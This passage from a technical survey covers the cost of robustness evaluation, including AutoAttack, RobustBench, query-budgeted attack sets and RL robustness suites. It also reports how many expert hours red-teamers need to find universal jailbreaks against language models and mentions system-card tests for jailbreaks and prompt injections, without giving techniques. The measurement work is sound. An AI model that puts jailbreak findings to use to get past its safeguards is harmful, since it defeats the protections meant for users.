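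The study didn't measure how much computation or time each successful attack took. It was meant to test whether the defences work at all, and it argues that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours isn't secure in the sense that cryptography is. A company that wants to deter casual misuse may still care whether an attack takes a minute or a day.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many harmful requests. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every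 system, and that the time needed is rising only for certain models and kinds of request.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. On one model, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, since a model's general capability had almost no relation to how well it resisted jailbreaks.

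With figures like these, the length of the test can determine the result. Four hours of testing would have been enough to break the 10-minute model but not the 7-hour one. A report of "no universal jailbreak found" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the hours spent, and even then it gives only a lower limit on the time those testers would have needed. Other testers might be faster, especially if they can start from methods that worked on an earlier model. Davies says that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If so, the 40-fold figure may understate the progress, because the newer models faced better attackers.

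Expert hours and TFLOPs per request measure different things. Someone who spends seven hours developing a universal jailbreak can use it on a thousand requests, which averages about 25 seconds per request. The compute to 50% risk is calculated as if the attacker starts again with every request.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, also include tests that don't measure effort in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns, and prompt injections. A static test replays a fixed set of prompts, so running it longer gives a more precise success rate for those prompts but can't find a new attack.

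## How benchmarks are built to fit a compute budget

A benchmark applies one test to many systems, so its organizers have to pick a test they have enough compute to run on all of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built *RobustBench* (2021) to measure the robustness of image classifiers as accurately as possible "within a reasonable computational budget". Their public ranking already held more than 120 evaluations. Designing an adaptive attack for each model would have taken a lot of expert time, so they run the same standard attack, AutoAttack, on every model.

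The ranking also fixes the perturbation size, ε. Testing ten sizes would take ten runs of AutoAttack instead of one. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, it is 4/255 under ℓ∞. These values come from earlier work and are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same.

RobustBench leaves out certificates because they often greatly underestimate robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. Each entry is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. If another attack succeeds on more inputs than AutoAttack, the benchmark lists the lower accuracy in a separate column.

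### Defences that go unranked

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence, each of which would make a standard test either much weaker or much more expensive.

To be included in the benchmark, a classifier must have useful gradients. If a defence rounds colour values, for example, the only part of AutoAttack that still works is Square, its gradient-free stage, and Croce and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks don't perform as well as gradient attacks. An analyst can design an attack that accounts for the rounding, but it is hard to turn that kind of custom work into a standard test.

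A classifier must also always give the same output for the same image. Attacking a randomized defence can require averaging the gradient over many runs, which multiplies the compute needed, and the attack may still be too weak. The label can also change between runs, so robust accuracy would need a new definition. The rule excludes classifiers produced by randomized smoothing, even though they come with robustness certificates.

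Defences that run their own optimization on each input are also excluded. Suppose a defence takes 100 gradient steps to clean up an image before classifying it. Each run then takes about 200 passes through the network. AutoAttack needs about 9,700 runs for an image that survives all its stages, or nearly 2 million passes. Computing gradients through the 100 steps would require even more. This rule would exclude Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, because it attacks every incoming image.

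Croce and colleagues argued that defences of these kinds, unless certified, often block gradient attacks without adding much robustness. They restricted entries to keep the ranking reliable, acknowledged that this could bias it, and promised to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. So a defence's absence from the ranking is not evidence that it is weak. The top entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, which fits the rules because it changes only the network's weights.

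AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three rules. One paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its defence, and AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%. More than ten percentage points of that drop came from adversarial images that Square found and the gradient stages missed. Croce and colleagues therefore reran Square with 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers the result by more than 0.2 points, so an evaluator who drops Square to save computation also loses this warning.

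### Dividing a fixed number of queries among attacks

AutoAttack always runs the same attacks, and the number of queries it needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) reverse this. They fix the number of queries and then look for the set of attacks that makes the best use of them. Their pool contains seven search methods, which they run with random restarts and with each of nine wrong labels as a target. All of them look for the smallest harmful perturbation. The selection works like this:

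1. Run every attack on 17 models for up to 1,000 queries per image, and record the smallest perturbation found so far after every ten queries.
2. Start with an empty set of attacks.
3. For each attack, work out how much the set's average optimality score (the measure from AttackBench) would rise if that attack received more queries. Divide the rise by the number of queries added.
4. Make the addition with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps.

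A greedy method ranks additions by points gained per query, so one that raises the score by 2 points for 200 queries comes before one that raises it by 3 points for 600. This is fast but may miss the best combination.

Scionis and colleagues saved the sets at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each set extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query set uses 2,400 queries for a version of APGD with the DLR loss, 800 for the same attack with cross-entropy, and 800 for the Fast Minimum-Norm attack.

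These budgets exclude the queries used for selection. Under ℓ∞, running three of the search methods with every restart and target takes 45,000 queries per image. For 1,000 images and 17 models, that is 765 million queries, though later users don't have to repeat them.

The test covered 30 models, 13 of which were not used in the selection. The table gives the number of those 13 on which the new sets did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size and then at the standard size alone. The last column compares average robust accuracy at the standard size, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

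| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 | Standard size, 4,000 | Standard size, 12,000 | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The new sets are clearly better under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the norm most defences train against, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard size, and it used at most 6,691 queries per image on these models.

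The whole-curve comparison favours the new sets in two ways. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten sizes and drew straight lines between the results. They also measured the new sets and AutoAttack against a frontier, the best results of their whole pool. The new sets are drawn from that pool, and AutoAttack isn't in it.

At 12,000 queries, the sets score an average of 99.6% under ℓ∞ on the 13 models, nearly matching the whole pool with about a quarter of its compute or less. There is no proof that the pool found the smallest harmful perturbations, so the score doesn't show that the sets come within 0.4% of the true worst case.

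Scionis and colleagues also use the tiers to reject weak models early. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries can't change the order. A stronger attack might also lower the established model's curve, however, so the new model ranks lower under these rules but may not be less robust.

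### Rankings that change with the perturbation size

A ranking at one perturbation size may not hold at another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank their models at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places somewhere in that range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

The Defense Optimality Index removes the need to choose a perturbation size. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an ideal model, which is as hard to fool on each image as the best real model for that image. The area under a model's curve equals the average size of the smallest perturbations that fool it. Since the denominator is the same for every model, the index ranks models by this average, and the ideal model affects their scores but not their order.

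The models ranked in almost the same order at all three query tiers. But the average includes resistance to perturbations far larger than the standard size, which may not matter to a user, and a few very robust images can raise it. It also still requires choosing a norm, and that choice can change the ranking. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

### Whether a short attack predicts a long one

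Although the order was stable across tiers, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* that a small query budget was not enough to compare models without adversarial training. They tested 42 pretrained image networks on the same 994 photographs. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. Then they attacked it with projected gradient descent, using 10 steps in one test and 200 in the other. The 10-step test took 2.15 GPU-hours for all the networks, and the 200-step test took 41.03.

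After the 10-step attack, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, but after the 200-step attack it classified only 8.4% of them correctly. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points between the two attacks. A network's survival rate after 10 steps did not predict its later drop, as the rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

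Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in data that the short test can record almost for free. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the logit of its closest rival, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. The gradient at the original image predicts how far one full-sized step would lower the margin. They define

drift = (drop after 10 steps − drop after one step) / predicted drop.

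Suppose the margin starts at 6 and the gradient predicts a drop of 3. One step lowers the margin by 2.4, and ten steps lower it by 4.5. The attack fails because a margin of 1.5 remains. The drift is the extra drop of 2.1 divided by the predicted drop of 3, or 0.7. A high drift means the attack kept finding better directions after its first step, so a longer attack will probably reduce the margin further. The rank correlation between a network's median drift and its later drop was 0.811, and 0.882 on a separate group of 11 networks.

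Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points in the long test. If an evaluator had enough compute to run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing by survival rate would find five, about as many as choosing at random. If the long test takes the same compute for every network, testing 11 networks takes about 13 GPU-hours, including the short test.

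These results may be weak evidence about the models in RobustBench. Four adversarially trained networks in the same study lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 attack steps. But Huang and colleagues chose a perturbation size, an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, small enough for ordinary networks to survive the short test. This was too easy for networks trained to resist larger perturbations, so the test doesn't show whether their accuracy would hold at those larger sizes.

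Evaluation cost also limits what researchers report about large models. Huang and colleagues cite a study of robust vision-language models that used only 1,000 images per dataset and gave no results under attack for its 13-billion-parameter model.

### Suites for reinforcement learning

Testing a learned policy properly can require training hundreds of adversaries. Public benchmark suites for reinforcement learning avoid this by using disturbances that need no training.

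*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, with disturbances to the policy's observations, its actions and the environment. Most of the paper's experiments add random noise or change quantities such as gravity, wind and the length of a robot's body. The suite can connect to any adversary, but it features a language model, which receives the current state and the latest rewards and is prompted for a slightly altered state that will disturb the policy. This did more damage than random noise of the same size. But the language model proposes only one state per call, without testing alternatives on the policy. In the experiments it acted only every 100 or 500 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps needs ten or two calls, compared with 1,000 for an attack at every step.

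*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses the policy's own gradients to alter each observation. It tests six policies with three attacks and no attack, and with seven defences and no defence, for a total of 192 combinations. At 600 episodes per combination, the benchmark runs 115,200 episodes. A ten-step attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes for every action, about 30 times the computation of running the policy alone.

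Some results suggest the attacks are weak. On a simulated moon lander, the one-step attack reduced one policy's score to 79% of its normal value, while the ten-step attack reduced it only to 85%. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that one step is enough, but the step size may be a better explanation. Each of the ten steps is a tenth of the allowed change, so an observation value that starts at its true reading reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes direction. The one-step attack goes straight to the limit. Both attacks also try to disrupt the next action rather than lower the total reward.

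One driving policy scored exactly 100% under every attack and every defence, including defences that badly disrupted another policy on the same task. It may have ignored its observations, in which case no attack on them could lower its score.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of the three suites, tests policies under 273 settings, with 20 episodes per setting for each of five training seeds. The two main sets of tests contain 264 of these settings. In 248 of them, the disturbance is random or scripted, such as gravity at 60% of its normal strength or a fixed delay. In 12, a simple rule bases the disturbance on the policy's chosen action, for instance by pushing against it. Only four search for the most disruptive perturbation, using an attack that tries to change the policy's action as much as possible. This attack was consistently weaker than a trained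 adversary in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Testing one policy for the Hopper robot on the main set's 24 settings takes 480 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each. The total is at most 480,000 steps, less than a quarter of what Andam and colleagues used to train a single adversary and roughly a nine-thousandth of what they used to test one policy.

Chen and colleagues test how policies perform under changes that might occur in use, and their tests suit that purpose. Robust training methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. But these scores are averages over settings, so a policy that scored 90 in 23 settings and 0 in the 24th would still average 86. To estimate a worst case, an evaluator would have to report the minimum score and search for disturbances that the benchmark leaves out.

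### What each saving costs in accuracy

Benchmarks save computation in several ways, and each introduces a different error:

| Choice | Error |
|---|---|
| Testing a subset of the inputs | Random, in either direction |
| Using one fixed attack | Robustness looks too high if the attack suits the model badly |
| Giving up on inputs that look hard to attack | Robustness looks too high |
| Limiting the number of simulations, as ARCH-COMP does | Rule violations go unnoticed |
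| Limiting the time for a proof, as VNN-COMP does | Certified accuracy is too low |
| Testing one perturbation size | The order of models may differ at other sizes |
| Offering several query tiers | Scores from different tiers aren't comparable |

Evaluators can stop attacking an input after the first success without introducing error into robust accuracy at that perturbation size, because one successful attack is enough to show that the model is not robust on that input. For language models, a risk–compute curve shows the attack success rate at every budget up to the limit, so evaluators do not have to choose a single budget.

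The error from a subset is easy to calculate. Suppose a model classifies half of 1,000 randomly chosen test images correctly under attack. The standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±3.1 percentage points. With 10,000 images, it shrinks to ±1 point.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than using a separate sample for each, because many images are easy or hard for both. Suppose the models score 50% and 52% on 1,000 images, and their results differ on 10% of them. The margin for the difference is then about ±2 points, compared with ±4.4 for two separate samples of 1,000, so 1,000 shared images are barely enough to distinguish the models. Leading models can be even closer than this. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the top three CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ scored within 1.3 points of each other against AutoAttack.

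Testing on more images doesn't correct the error caused by a weak attack. The defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% has a true robust accuracy of 7.4% or lower. Testing it on 10,000 images with the original attack would give a margin of ±1 point, but that margin covers only the sampling error in accuracy under that attack.

Whether to use extra computation for longer attacks or more images depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues found that tripling the query budget from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered robust accuracy under ℓ∞ by at most 0.6 points on any of their 30 models. For models like these, it is better to use the same extra computation to test 3,000 images instead of 1,000, which would narrow the sampling margin from ±3.1 to ±1.8 points. Under ℓ1, the longer attack lowered robust accuracy by up to 3.2 points, so the choice is less clear. For ViT-B/16, the 10-step attack was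 off by more than 50 points, and testing more images would not have corrected that error.

An evaluator can find out which case applies by running a long attack on a few images. A 200-step attack on 100 images takes twice as much computation as a 10-step attack on 1,000. With 100 images, the sampling margin is about ±10 points at worst, so a fall from 60% to 8% would be clear.
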